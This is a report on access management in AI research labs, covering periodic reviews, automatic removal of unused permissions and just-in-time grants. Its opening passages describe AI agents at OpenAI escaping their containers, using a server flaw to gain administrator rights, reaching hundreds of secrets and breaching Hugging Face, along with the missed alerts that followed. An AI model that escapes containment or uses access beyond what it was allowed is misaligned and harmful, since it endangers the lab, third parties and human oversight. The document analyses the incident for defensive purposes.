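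OpenAI had avoided giving each job a separate identity, which would have required engineers to change templates, services and old scripts. It later had to change many of them anyway, while researchers waited to restart their jobs. Separate identities would have made it easier to decide which jobs could safely return, but they would not have prevented the shutdown entirely, because OpenAI would still have had to find out what the agents had done.

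### Whether access was the main fault

Horatau sees the incident as an ordinary security failure. OpenAI put agents trained to find software flaws in separate containers, then let them all use one internet-connected server. On this view, the company should have expected an agent to break out of its container eventually and should have limited what it could reach next. OpenAI's repairs lend this view some support, since they included removing vulnerable shared services and reducing standing privileges.

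The events of early July suggest that the shared credential itself was not to blame. After OpenAI removed it from new jobs, the agents got out again within days by a different route. Even in June, giving each job a separate credential might not have stopped them, because a flaw in the server turned a limited credential into an administrator's. But with separate credentials, OpenAI would have known which job had exploited the flaw and could have revoked only that job's credential.

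OpenAI gives more weight to the unknown flaws and to its failure to act on early signs, some of which it has acknowledged should have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* likewise emphasises the alert of 27 June, when responders correctly connected the suspicious activity to a test and let it continue. A team had noticed the messages a month earlier, but the leaders who handled the outage on 5 July did not understand their importance.

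Better attribution would not have solved this, because the responders already knew in June which test was involved. Those who knew either lacked the authority to stop it or did not think they should. OpenAI has since set clearer rules on who can halt a run. Staff are now expected to pause the activity if they cannot tell within 30 minutes of a severe alert whether it is a false alarm. The company believes its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

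Acting faster on the alerts would probably have prevented more harm than any single change to permissions. But it could not have been enough on its own, because OpenAI stopped the tests on 5 July and restarted them two days later with the wrong idea of what had happened. A limit on how many secrets the agents could reach would have helped even if staff misread the alerts. If the credentials the agents found on 19 July had opened ten secrets instead of 956, the same flaws and delays would have done much less damage. The case against broad access is even stronger at Hugging Face, where one service credential could control several clusters.

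Permissions also do not explain why the agents tried to leave their containers. Researchers from the independent organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports researchers' warnings that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI found that the models were over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when it ran them with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT. A lab that tests agents without those safeguards therefore has more reason to limit what they can reach.

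## Periodic access reviews: the NIST requirement and how reviewers behave

In several of the cases so far, unneeded access stayed open because nobody was responsible for checking it. Periodic access reviews make managers or system owners responsible, and many organisations hold these reviews because a security standard requires them. One widely used standard is SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, which is also the source of the 60 controls that NIST adapted for supercomputers.

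### What the standard requires

The control *AC-2 Account Management* covers an account from its creation to its removal. An organisation must appoint account managers, approve new accounts, set conditions for joining a group or role, and monitor how people use their accounts. It must notify account managers within a fixed time when someone leaves, transfers or no longer needs the same access. It must also review its accounts regularly. If people share an account, the organisation needs a process for changing the password or key when one of them leaves the group, according to Open Security Architecture.

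The same control covers service accounts. NIST's explanation, which appears in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 AC-2 Mappings*, lists them as an account type and suggests that organisations may want to prohibit shared and group accounts because of the added risk.

A second control, AC-6(7), covers what accounts can do. The organisation must periodically review the privileges it has given to certain classes of users, check that those users still need them, and reassign or remove any they don't. STIGViewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* lists this control for systems where a breach would do moderate or high harm, whereas AC-2 also applies to low-harm systems.

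Under both controls, each organisation sets how often to hold reviews, and under AC-6(7) it also chooses whose privileges to examine. A lab could therefore satisfy AC-6(7) by reviewing its cloud administrators' privileges once a year, without checking who can read its checkpoints.

US federal agencies must follow NIST's catalogue. For example, the U.S. Department of Education (2025) publishes an access control standard that fills in the values NIST leaves blank. Private companies more often follow SOC 2, a set of criteria outside auditors use to report on a company's controls, or ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. Customers often ask for one or the other before they buy software. The requirements overlap considerably. One published mapping, *AC-02 Account Management*, pairs NIST's control with three sections of ISO 27002, the guidance that accompanies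 ISO 27001, and with the SOC 2 criteria on access. Another common control, myctrl.tools' *IAC-17—Periodic Review of Account Privileges*, explicitly includes service accounts in the review and maps to SOC 2 and to US health care and New York financial rules.

### One review from start to finish

A review begins when someone exports the entitlements from the cluster, the storage system, the code repositories and the cloud console, then uses personnel records to match each account to a person. Groll (2025), in *Sustainable Compliance in Identity and Access Management*, describes a large European company that combined records from its personnel system and 13 applications. The company showed reviewers a person and a permission on each line and left out the technical account connecting them, because reviewers found this easier to understand.

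The export from a research lab might contain lines like these invented ones:

| Identity | Entitlement | What it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher, evaluation team | ml-stor-rw-07 | Reading and overwriting the speech team's datasets |
| Researcher, evaluation team | grp-research-all | Everything the group's members can open |
| svc-eval-nightly | ckpt-read | Reading every new checkpoint |

A reviewer may well see only the first two columns.

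Next, the lab assigns each line to a reviewer. IDPro, a professional association for identity management, distinguishes reviews by managers, privilege owners and system owners. A manager knows what the researcher is working on but may not know what "ml-stor-rw-07" gives access to, and the storage administrator, who does know, may never have met the researcher.

The reviewer then decides whether to keep or remove each entitlement, and an administrator or a program carries out the removals. Some products let the reviewer remove access directly. Okta's *Security access reviews* describes a tool that lets reviewers withdraw a single entitlement or the group membership behind it, and restore the access while the review is still open. Someone should test that each removal has taken effect. In the Beijing case, the company told staff they had lost access to the old cluster, but their logins still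 worked.

Finally, the lab keeps a record of who decided what and when, and when the access ended. An auditor can easily use this record to confirm that the review took place, but not to judge whether the decisions were right, because a manager who approves every line in five minutes produces much the same paperwork as one who investigates each line.

### How many decisions each manager faces

As an illustration, suppose a lab has 600 staff with 52 entitlements each, the number a person in the opening section's model holds after three years. The review then has 31,200 lines, or 520 for each of 60 managers.

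A manager who spends ten seconds on each line finishes the list in about 87 minutes. Spending two minutes a line, which allows time to look up a role or message the employee, takes about 17 hours. Four reviews a year at that slower pace would take each manager 69 hours and the lab about 4,160.

People in that model need only about 10 of their 52 entitlements after three years. To decide every line correctly, a manager would therefore need the confidence to remove about 420 of the 520. The 520 also excludes service accounts, which may outnumber the staff.

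### Experiments on reviewers

Researchers first asked whether a better interface would help reviewers. In *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed people about access reviews and found that scale, technical complexity, frequency, human error and exceptional cases made the work difficult. They concluded that reviewers need to know about the user, the user's job, the user's current access and how that access has changed.

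They designed an interface called AuthzMap around those needs and compared it with two commercial systems in a study with 340 participants. Participants worked faster with AuthzMap in five of the seven tasks. They were more accurate in one task and less accurate in another. Jaferian's thesis, *User-centered design of identity and access management systems*, reports 430 participants but the same gains. A clearer interface evidently saves reviewers time, which matters when a manager has 520 lines to review, but the study gives little reason to expect better decisions.

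In a newer experiment, reported in *Digital Nudges for Access Reviews* (2024), Baumer, Reittinger and colleagues tested whether a preselected answer on the screen affects the outcome. They asked 102 students in Germany to review 160 entitlements, half necessary and half surplus, in an imaginary marketing department. A one-page description of the department's three teams contained enough information to judge every entitlement correctly. They randomly divided the students into three groups of 34.

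| Answer already selected | Average time | Entitlements kept | Surplus among those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26 minutes | 57.8% | 21.0% |
| Keep | 19 minutes | 58.7% | 20.8% |
| Remove | 21 minutes | 51.8% | 22.9% |

A perfect reviewer would have kept 50% of the entitlements, none of them surplus. Preselecting "remove" led students to remove about ten more entitlements each than students given no preselected answer, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. Preselected answers mainly made the task quicker and less tiring. Two students seem to have accepted the preselected answer on every line, one keeping everything and the other removing everything.

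Going by the study's averages, a typical student left about 19 of the 80 surplus entitlements in place and wrongly removed about nine of the 80 necessary ones. This is considerably better than no review, but the students had a page with all the answers, half of the list was surplus, and their mistakes could not cut anyone off from real work. They spent about eight seconds on each line, close to the faster pace in the example above. A manager working that fast without the answers will probably do worse.

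Students who took longer were not generally more accurate, but the six who finished in six minutes or less did poorly. On a measure that combines both kinds of mistake, they averaged 77.1%, compared with 91.2% for all participants. They would have scored 87.2% by leaving every entitlement unchanged. Six people are too few to establish a minimum review time, but a lab could reasonably ask a second person to check reviews completed unusually quickly.

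Two of the four researchers work for Nexis, which makes access-review software, and the students used its product. The main result does little to promote that product, though, since the feature tested did not improve accuracy.

### What reviewers removed in a real company

Groll, who has also worked with Nexis, analysed one quarterly review at the European company, which has more than 15,000 employees. The 855 reviewers had to make 71,464 decisions, or about 84 each, far fewer than 520.

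| Outcome | Decisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | 67,116 | 93.9% |
| Remove | 887 | 1.2% |
| No answer | 3,461 | 4.8% |

A low removal rate could mean that the company had little surplus access left, especially as it holds reviews every quarter. Baumer and colleagues interviewed ten experts, who guessed that 22.8% of access in medium and large organisations is excessive. At that rate, the company would have had about 16,300 surplus entitlements, and the reviewers would have removed roughly one in 18. The experts' figure is an informed opinion about such organisations in general, so it may not hold for this company.

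The removals also suggest that reviews have a limited effect on privilege creep. Removing 1.2% a quarter is about 0.4% a month, a fifth of the 2% monthly removal rate in the opening section's model. The company presumably also removes access when people leave or change jobs, so its total removal rate would be higher.

Groll also looked for mistaken approvals, using a method that trains a small statistical model on each reviewer's decisions. To check an approval, the method uses the other reviewers' models to predict how they would have decided the same line, giving more weight to models based on more relevant decisions. It flags the approval if the combined prediction differs from it strongly enough. In a set of 36,181 decisions about one large application, it flagged 33 approvals, and the company confirmed that 30 were wrong.

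Those 30 errors show that the flags were usually right, but not how many other mistakes the program missed. Groll had chosen strict settings so that the company would have only a few cases to check. In one case, a manager knew that two employees had left the company and marked their access for removal, but a system administrator who had not heard approved four of their other permissions. In other cases, reviewers had apparently pressed the wrong button or decided too quickly.

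### Why reviewers approve by default

Reviewers often can't tell what they are approving. Permission names such as "ml-stor-rw-07" make sense to the engineer who created them, but the descriptions may be missing or out of date. The reviewer then has to interrupt someone to ask what a name means, and may have to ask again for the next entry.

The list also may not show whether anyone uses the access. If a researcher has not opened a dataset for 14 months, a manager who sees the date of last use could ask whether the researcher still needs it, but one who sees only the researcher's name and a role has to guess.

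Reviewers also have an incentive to leave access alone, because a wrong removal attracts complaints and a wrong approval rarely does. Baumer and colleagues add that a reviewer who wrongly removes access takes the blame alone, while one who wrongly approves it shares the blame with everyone who approved it in earlier reviews.

Blame cannot be the whole explanation, because the students risked nothing and still kept too much, even though half of the list was surplus. The researchers suggest that people prefer to leave existing arrangements alone. Their data cannot confirm this, but an existing inclination to keep things would explain why preselecting "keep" had so little effect.

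Forcing reviewers to put in more effort can backfire. An expert at an insurance company recalled that when reviewers had to write a note for the entitlements under review, one typed question marks into every box. Another expert said reminder emails increase participation, but some people filter them out. Baumer and colleagues also report that some organisations hold quarterly reviews when the rules require only yearly ones, in case too few people take part. That multiplies the work for managers who are already inclined to rush it.

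### What a review misses in a research lab

If the lab builds its review from a list of staff and their supervisors, it may miss the nightly evaluation job's service account because the job has no manager, particularly if the engineer who created the account has left. The usual fix is to give each service account a named owner and make transferring ownership part of the process for leaving the company. AC-2 already requires organisations to have account managers and to coordinate account management with departures and transfers.

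The evidence for giving service accounts named owners is indirect, because neither experiment included such accounts. Groll's example of the two departed employees suggests that ownership helps only if the owner has the relevant knowledge. A team lead who owns the six service accounts that the team's jobs use is much more likely to recognise an unneeded one than an infrastructure engineer who inherits 200 and will probably approve them all.

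Group membership also hides access. A reviewer may approve "grp-research-all" because the researcher belongs to the research department, without realising that members of the group can also overwrite the speech datasets. Removing the researcher from the group would revoke that right, but also every other right the group provides. The reviewer needs to see each of these rights and when the researcher last used it.

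Usage data beside each line might help reviewers, but Kern (2026) explains why many organisations cannot provide it. They may not have the logs, and rules against monitoring employees may restrict their use. The logs can also be hard to interpret. For example, a right that a researcher uses only to recover a failed run can look unnecessary for a year. The published experiments did not test usage data on its own, so its effect on reviewers' decisions is uncertain. It could do more when software uses it to remove unused permissions without waiting for a manager.

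Some products give reviewers other kinds of context. Oracle's *Perform Access Review* describes a recommendation based on recent changes to the person's profile and on comparisons with colleagues who have the same manager, job or department. These comparisons can reveal an entitlement that only one person on the team has. They are less useful if the lab has been giving newcomers the same access as existing colleagues, because everyone then has the same unneeded access and it looks normal.

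A periodic review also does nothing about access that someone gains and uses between two reviews. The agents at OpenAI held administrator rights on the package server for nine days before the company took it offline. A quarterly check on a random date would have had about a one in ten chance of falling within those nine days. The chance would be much smaller for a thief who needs only an afternoon to copy model weights.

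Extra reviews when someone changes projects would catch one common kind of excess access sooner. AC-2 supports this by requiring that account managers be notified when a person's need for access changes. *Rethinking User Access Certifications*, published by the IT auditors' association ISACA, argues that reviews mattered so much in the past because administrators added and removed access by hand, often from paper forms, and reviews could correct their mistakes. Access now more often depends on an identity system that can respond to personnel changes automatically. Personnel records miss many project changes, so a research lab would need another signal, such as a change in the project to which the scheduler charges a researcher's computing time.

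There is some evidence that job changes leave surplus access that a lab could find. Kern used records of job changes at a pharmaceutical technology company with 35,559 digital identities to derive rules about which roles people usually gain or lose when their department or job title changes. In 1,157 cases, someone's current roles contradicted one of 20 strong rules. The company's experts checked a selection of these cases and agreed that some probably involved excessive access, but they did not have time to examine them all. The study therefore supports using job changes to choose what to review, though it did not test whether managers would then remove more access.

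The remaining fix is to let access expire when no reviewer responds. At the European company, this rule would have removed the 3,461 entitlements that received no decision, almost four times as many as the reviewers removed deliberately. If only 22.8% of these entitlements should have been removed, in line with the experts' figure, more than three-quarters of the removals would have been mistakes. The experiment with preselected answers also suggests caution, since students who had "remove" preselected removed more access without becoming more accurate.

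The rule is easiest to defend for access that is dangerous to leave open and quick to restore, such as a researcher's right to download unreleased weights. It is riskier for a service account that saves checkpoints during a long training run, because the run could stop while the manager is on holiday. A lab could first warn the owner and a deputy, then suspend the account when someone is available to restore it. Signed storage links never appear in the export, so reviewers would not be asked about them, and the lab has to set their expiry dates when it creates them.

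## Automatic removal of unused permissions: Netflix's Repokid and its successors

A manager who reviews access often has to guess whether anyone still uses it, although cloud platforms record much of that use. Netflix runs its applications on AWS, Amazon's cloud platform, and in 2017 it began building software that removes permissions when those records show no recent use. Travis McPeak, one of the developers, told Farrow (2018) in *Interview with Travis McPeak* that Netflix built it because security teams could not review every application by hand and so reviewed only the important ones.

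Developers struggle to do the work themselves because there are so many permissions to choose from. AWS had 9,286 in 2021, according to *Least Privilege, Automated and Gift Wrapped for You* (Security Boulevard, 2021), which McPeak wrote as an adviser to Ermetic, a seller of permission tools. Two years later, *Identifying & Reducing Permission Explosion in AWS* (Moolrajani, 2023) put the number at about 13,750. A developer who wants to save a file may not know which of several similar permissions allows it.

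### How Aardvark and Repokid work

On AWS, a program gets its permissions by taking on a role, and the role's policies list what it may do. Netflix's *Aardvark* (2017) collects the date each role last used each cloud service. Netflix's *Repokid* uses those dates to edit the policies.

1. When a developer creates an application, Netflix's deployment software gives it a role with a default set of mostly harmless permissions. The security team reviews only unusual or dangerous requests.
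2. About once a day, Aardvark fetches the latest dates from AWS and stores them in one database.
3. Repokid skips roles less than 90 days old, roles whose owners have opted out, and roles on an exclusion list. The list is mainly for programs that do something necessary but rare.
4. For each remaining role, Repokid works out which services the role may use but has not used recently. An administrator can remove those permissions immediately or schedule the removal, which by default leaves seven days for objections.
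5. Repokid saves the old policy and replaces it with one that omits the unused permissions. If something breaks, an administrator can restore any saved version with one command.

Suppose a nightly evaluation job has permission to use storage, a database and a message queue, but only ever reads files from storage. Repokid would remove its access to the database and the queue, but not its permission to delete files, because the last-use dates cover a whole service and the job uses storage every night. *Comparison to other tools*, in the documentation for Policy Sentry, a program that writes new policies, names this as Repokid's main shortcoming. Inside Netflix the method was more precise because it also used AWS's log of individual requests, according to tl;dr sec's *Netflix’s Layered Approach to Reducing Risk of Credential Compromise*.

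In every cloud account it manages, Repokid needs a role that can delete any other role or rewrite that role's policy. An intruder who took over Repokid could write any permission into any role, so Repokid has some of the widest effective access in the company.

### What Netflix said about the results

In *Netflix's Layered Approach to Reducing Risk of Credential Compromise*, McPeak summed up the outcome by claiming that applications converge to least privilege and unused applications converge to zero permissions. Neither claim comes with a count of the permissions removed or the applications broken.

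The second claim is more convincing and probably describes the greater benefit. A forgotten application keeps its original permissions but nobody installs its security fixes, so it becomes easier to break into every year. Repokid can remove every permission from its role even if no manager remembers that the application exists, and an intruder then gains little by breaking in.

Removal also made it easier to grant access. McPeak told Farrow that a developer who wanted a permission back needed only a quick conversation with the security team, not a full review. If the developer turned out not to need it, Repokid would take it away again.

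Netflix last changed Repokid's public code in July 2023 and Aardvark's in October 2023. Netflix may still run private versions, but a lab that adopted the public ones now would have to maintain them itself. Labs are more likely to use the tools that cloud providers have since built.

### What the cloud providers offer

Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* describes a tool that compares each identity's permissions with those it used in the last 90 days, then suggests removing a role or replacing it with a narrower one. Google Cloud notes in an example that the common Project Editor role carries more than 2,000 permissions, so these changes can greatly reduce what an identity is allowed to do.

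Google's tool also uses a statistical model to try to predict future needs. If people who use permissions A and B usually use C as well, the tool may recommend keeping C for someone who has used only A and B. This could preserve a permission that a researcher needs twice a year, if other people use it more often.

AWS searches for unused roles, passwords, access keys and permissions. By default, its Access Analyzer looks for access that has gone unused for 90 days, but this window can be set to anything from 1 to 365 days, according to AWS's *UnusedAccessConfiguration*. AWS's *Understanding unused access findings in Security Hub* describes a second version, which has a fixed window and repeats the check every 24 hours.

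| Tool | Observation window | Who makes the change |
|---|---|---|
| Repokid | Adjustable; exempts roles under 90 days old by default | The software |
| Google Cloud role recommendations | Up to 90 days | An administrator |
| AWS Access Analyzer | 1 to 365 days | An administrator |
| AWS Security Hub | 90 days | An administrator |

The providers' tools only recommend changes, so a busy administrator can ignore them, just as a busy manager can approve a whole access review without checking it. Recommending changes is safer than making them automatically for a provider with millions of customers, because it can't know which of their programs matter.

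Both providers' tools also miss some of the access that matters most in a research lab. Google's does not account for Kubernetes' own access rules or access lists on individual files, and it makes no recommendations for roles granted conditionally. A lab that schedules training jobs with Kubernetes would have to check its Kubernetes permissions separately.

AWS records when an identity last performed many management actions, such as deleting a storage bucket, but keeps no such record for reading a stored file. The tool can therefore detect that a role has used the storage service, but not whether it has read a checkpoint. AWS's *Refine unused access using IAM Access Analyzer recommendations* gives an example in which the narrower policy still allows the role to read files in every bucket. The tool removes unused actions from a policy but leaves its list of resources unchanged. A researcher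 who can read 50 buckets of model weights and has opened only one would keep access to all 50. To find the 49 unused buckets, the lab needs logs of individual file requests.

AWS also does not track use of the right to assign a role to a program. Someone with that right may be able to start a program that has more access than they do.

### How much access goes unused

Moolrajani, a security engineer at Motive, found that half of the permissions in the company's roles were unused. Motive makes software for vehicle fleets, not permission tools, so it had less reason than a vendor of such tools to look for a dramatic figure.

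A simple count treats a permission that one person used once as fully used. Moolrajani therefore gave each permission in a role a score:

utilisation = (*d*/*D*) × (*n*/*N*)

A permission's utilisation is (*n*/*N*) × (*d*/*D*), where *n* of the role's *N* members used the permission and the median user did so on *d* of the *D* days observed. If five of 20 members used a permission, and the median user did so on nine of 90 days, its utilisation is 0.25 × 0.1, or 0.025. The average across Motive's permissions was 0.07.

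Moolrajani then reduced a role for software testers in stages.

| Stage | Permissions left |
|---|---|
| Original role | 763 |
| After removing rights to kinds of resource that nobody used | 618 |
| After removing the other unused rights | 476 |
| After removing rarely used rights | 286 |

The last stage removed the most permissions and carried the greatest risk, because people had used all 190 of them. Motive's automated version runs weekly and sets the limit at a utilisation of 0.1 over 90 days. Even a permission that everyone in the role used would fall below that limit if they typically used it on eight days or fewer. Most permissions that matter only in an emergency would also fall below it.

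Splitting a role can be gentler than automatically removing permissions. At Motive, 29 administrators shared a role with 75 permissions. After Moolrajani created smaller roles for particular teams, the average administrator had 32 permissions.

Researchers have also tried to derive whole policies from logs. *Using Constraint Programming and Graph Representation Learning for Generating Interpretable Cloud Security* (Kazdagli, Tiwari and Kumar, 2022) draws on 6 to 12 months of records from eight companies, each with 13 to 150 cloud users. All three researchers worked for both universities and Symmetry Systems, a data security vendor.

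Kazdagli and colleagues call a permission *dormant* if an identity has it but never uses it. They say organisations don't block each person from every data store that person has not used, because administrators would have to keep a separate policy for each person and update it whenever someone changed teams. Their program sorts people into a limited number of groups. A person can open a data store only if both the old policy and the new group allow it, so the change can never give anyone more access. The program looks for the groups that leave the fewest dormant permissions without blocking anyone from a data store they have used.

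If one researcher has used datasets A and B and another has used B and C, a group they share must include all three, so each may keep one dormant permission. Separate groups would remove both, but giving every person their own group would defeat the purpose of grouping. Kazdagli and colleagues think leaving a small share of dormant permissions in place, such as 15%, is acceptable if administrators can understand the groups. In their simulations of stolen accounts, the new policies significantly reduced the damage.

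Yeboah-Duako and Datta worked from source code instead of logs, so their figures are not directly comparable with Motive's 50%. They also found that 18.8% of the Lambda applications they examined had unnecessary permissions that an intruder could use to gain further access. Unlike logs, source code can show that a program will need a permission for a recovery routine that has never run. But this method can't be used for people who type commands by hand, because they have no source code to analyse.

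### What an observation window misses

Every tool based on usage has to decide how long a permission must go unused before it counts as surplus. Suppose that someone uses a permission λ times a year on average, at random and independent times. The number of uses in *W* days then follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing none is

exp(−λ*W*/365)

| Uses per year | 30-day window | 90-day window | 365-day window |
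|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92% | 78% | 37% |
| 2 | 85% | 61% | 14% |
| 4 | 72% | 37% | 2% |
| 12 | 37% | 5% | Almost 0% |

A needed permission used four times a year would look unused in 37% of 90-day windows. To bring that down to 5%, the lab would have to watch for about 273 days. For a permission used once a year, that would take three years, far longer than the longest window AWS offers.

These figures are for a single check, but a tool that checks every day will flag the permission as soon as any gap between uses exceeds 90 days. Each gap has a 37% chance of being that long, so the chance that at least one of four successive gaps will be is 1 − (1 − 0.37)^4, or about 85%. If nobody intervenes, automatic removal at 90 days will almost certainly interrupt such work eventually.

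Research use is also less evenly spread than the formula assumes. A team may finish the experiments for a paper in January, then need the same dataset in May because a reviewer has asked for another comparison. Someone who suspects that a fault entered a model last autumn may need a checkpoint that nobody has opened since. The people involved can predict both uses, but the logs contain no activity for months. Regularly scheduled use can also be missed. AWS gives the example of a backup role that runs at the end of each month and appears unused in a 28-day window.

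A longer window reduces these mistakes but leaves more unneeded entitlements in place. In the opening section's model, a person gains two entitlements a month and needs each for five months on average. If the person uses each one regularly until the need ends, a 90-day window removes it about eight months after it was granted, and the person's total levels off at about 16. With a 365-day window, the total levels off at about 34. Both are well below the 52 that the person held after three years under the model's slow removal.

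A lab can set different inactivity windows for different permissions. It might allow 30 days for the right to download unreleased weights and a year for the permissions of an account that restores failed training runs. The choice depends on how much harm an unused permission could do and how much disruption removing it by mistake would cause.

### What a wrong removal costs

If a researcher loses access to an old dataset and can get it back in 15 minutes, a 37% chance of error means an average delay of less than six minutes. But a failed training run that leaves 10,000 GPUs idle for six hours overnight wastes $120,000, at an illustrative price of $2 per GPU per hour. The same chance of error then means an expected loss of about $45,000.

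The permissions that are dangerous to remove are often the ones a job needs only after a failure. A training job writes checkpoints throughout its run but may read one only when it restarts after a crash. If the job has run without a fault for five weeks and the lab uses a 30-day window, a tool that distinguishes reading from writing could classify the read permission as unused. If an administrator removes it and a machine then fails, the job cannot load its last checkpoint. Repokid's coarser dates would avoid this mistake because they would show only that the job was using storage.

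Repokid's saved policies make most mistakes easy to correct. An administrator can restore one without working out which permission was missing, and so is less tempted to stop the error by granting everything. But somebody must first notice the failure. An application that serves Netflix's customers all day will probably fail within minutes of losing a permission it needs, while a script that a researcher runs twice a year may fail months later, when nobody remembers the change.

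A trial period can catch mistakes by allowing requests that the new policy would refuse and logging them, much as Microsoft's "Log" setting does for storage links with excessive lifetimes. But it catches a mistake only if someone uses the permission during the trial. Adding a 30-day trial to a 90-day window has the same effect as a 120-day window, reducing the chance of error for a permission used four times a year from 37% to 27%. A recovery drill is more informative because staff deliberately restore a checkpoint and see which permissions they need. Repeating the drill every two months also keeps those permissions in the usage records.

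Warning people before removing their permissions lets them point out needs that the logs don't show. A researcher told that access to a dataset will end in seven days can reply that they may still need it because their paper is under review. In 2018, Netflix was working on ways for developers to postpone or block such changes. This approach requires each role to have an owner who reads the warnings, and some owners will block every change to be safe. A lab could limit this by making exemptions expire after a few months, so that owners have to ask again.

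### Why use does not prove need

McPeak told Farrow that Repokid eventually produced "perfect least-privilege policies" because everything left in them was in use. But least privilege means granting only the access a task needs, and people and programs use plenty of access they don't need.

A tool like Repokid would not have removed the agents' unneeded permission to write files on OpenAI's package server, because they were regularly using it to leave messages. Likewise, if an employee searches executives' travel plans, the logs show that the employee uses those documents, so the tool would keep that access too.

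Usage records can make a permission look active even when nobody has used it to do anything. AWS counts refused requests when it reports the last use of a service, and Google counts a permission as used when a program checks whether it has that permission. A monthly script that lists everyone's permissions could therefore prevent any of them from being removed as unused. Intruders often make similar requests after stealing a credential, to find out what it can do, and these could make a dormant permission look active just when the lab most needs to remove it. Netflix made use of this probing by alerting its security team when anyone called a service that the company did not normally use.

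Policies derived from logs have this problem too. Kazdagli and colleagues require every new policy to preserve the access people have already used, so an employee who has been reading another team's data can continue. Similarly, Google's tool flags service accounts that can act as other service accounts, but it does not recommend removing that permission from an account that is using it.

Someone who knows the work still has to decide whether regular use of a permission is justified, but automatic removal can give that person more time for each decision. In the earlier example of a manager with 520 entitlements to review, removing an unused half would leave 260, so the manager could spend twice as long on each.

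## Access that expires: OpenAI's AccessManager and just-in-time grants

Software that removes unused permissions will sometimes remove one that a researcher needs again. Google Cloud's *Privileged Access Manager overview* describes a gentler option for roles flagged by Google's recommendation tool, in which the administrator withdraws the permanent role but lets people request it for a limited time. A researcher who loses a role by mistake then waits only a short time to get it back, and the renewed access expires. In June 2024, OpenAI described AccessManager, its own internal service for just-in-time access, which handled requests from its researchers and developers.

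### How AccessManager worked in 2024

A researcher who needed a dataset, for example, searched for it in AccessManager, and GPT-4 suggested roles that would grant access to it. Each role's policy determined who had to approve the request. Policies could be lenient for ordinary resources, but storage for model weights required multi-party approval. Grants for sensitive resources expired after a set period unless someone renewed them.

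OpenAI added GPT-4's role suggestions to steer people away from broad, generic roles. GPT-4 could suggest the wrong role, so OpenAI relied on the requester to notice, and on approvers where the policy required them. Requesters are probably more likely to notice a role that is too narrow than one that is too broad, because only the narrow one stops their work.

An entitlement usually survives an access review if the manager does nothing, whereas a grant in AccessManager expired if nobody acted. In the opening section's model, someone who gains two entitlements a month, and needs each for five months on average, holds 52 after three years because removal is slow. If every grant lasted three months and people renewed only what they still needed, the same person would hold about 12 at a time, of which 10 would be necessary. Most of the benefit would disappear if people renewed everything out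 of habit.

OpenAI also allowed exceptions. It wrote that research can require rapid infrastructure changes and that exceptions are sometimes vital, provided that other controls make up for them. It did not say how many exceptions it had made, whether they expired, how long a normal grant lasted, or how many people had to approve one.

### What OpenAI has said since

Two years later, OpenAI was still trying to reduce permanent access. In a mid-2026 job notice, *Engineering Manager, Identity & Access Platform*, it sought someone to "replace broad standing privilege with risk-tiered access". Routine access would become automatic, while sensitive access would be narrow and temporary. The wording suggests that a good deal of permanent access remained, but a job notice describes intended work and can't show how much.

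The notice also extends AccessManager to AI agents. Under it, agents and other programs should have permissions limited to particular actions and times, and should not use shared credentials. OpenAI had not finished that work by July 2026, when agents misused a credential that many research jobs shared.

Another planned part is a map of who can reach which resource, with each resource's owner and sensitivity. This could help approvers understand permission names like "ml-stor-rw-07". Two other OpenAI notices cover related work. *Software Engineer, Identity Infrastructure Engineering* describes tools that replace credentials automatically across several companies' clouds. *Senior Staff Software Engineer, Identity Infrastructure Engineering*, still open in October 2026, describes access governance and policy enforcement.

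OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* still lists multi-party approval among the protections for unreleased weights, along with multi-factor authentication and detailed logging. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reconfigured its research environment to reduce standing privileges, but did not say by how much. It has since named agent identity as one of its controls on the persistent agents it runs internally.

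### The same mechanism at Microsoft, Google and Amazon

A lab that can't build its own AccessManager can use a cloud provider's version, and the steps are similar across providers. An administrator lists who may request a role and for how long. Someone on the list makes a request, usually with a reason, and waits for approval if the role needs it. The software then adds the permission and removes it when the time is up.

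| | Microsoft Entra | Google Cloud | AWS's TEAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest grant | 24 hours | Set by the administrator | Set by the administrator, up to 8,000 hours |
| Approval | Optional | Optional, with up to two rounds of five approvals | Optional, and nobody can approve their own request |
| Known weakness | A role activated on one device also works on another | Other software can overwrite the temporary permission | A session can outlast the grant |

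Microsoft's *Configure Azure resource role settings in Privileged Identity Management* distinguishes people who have a role from those who are "eligible" to activate it. An administrator can make eligibility permanent, but then a researcher who changes teams can still activate the old role whenever they like unless someone removes them, so privilege creep continues through eligibility. The administrator can instead set an end date for eligibility, which solves this problem as long as someone checks that the researcher still needs the role before renewing it.

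Google's tool has more options for approval. It can notify other staff of a request, and a program can act as an approver by checking that the requester's support ticket exists. Microsoft and AWS both let requesters enter a ticket number, but neither checks it. Google's tool edits the same permission lists that other software manages. A lab that uses Terraform, a program for configuring cloud systems from code, therefore has to set it up not to undo the temporary changes.

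TEAM is free software that a company runs in its own AWS account. AWS's *Temporary elevated access management with IAM Identity Center* explains that approvers can belong to the requester's own team, which makes approval quicker but perhaps less independent. According to AWS's *TEAM Policies*, an administrator can allow grants of up to 8,000 hours, or about 11 months, which is effectively standing access. AWS also has a built-in service that grants temporary access to individual machines and can approve on-call engineers automatically.

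Just-in-time tools can themselves be faulty. Mondoo's *CVE-2025-1969* describes a flaw that let a TEAM user fake an approval, which AWS has fixed.

### What two companies have reported

ConductorOne's *Inside Instacart's Just-in-Time Access Playbook* reports that Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, eliminated standing access to AWS, extended temporary access to business software such as the payment service Stripe, and completed nearly 70,000 automated access tasks. Instacart's staff also spent much less time on access reviews, as one would expect if most grants expire before a reviewer sees them.

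ConductorOne supplied the software, so it had an incentive to choose a satisfied customer. The 70,000 tasks show that a company can handle many requests if software automates most of the work, but they do not measure how long engineers waited or how many permissions were removed. Instacart's engineers presumably need elevated access mainly for short repairs, while a researcher may need the same checkpoints for months.

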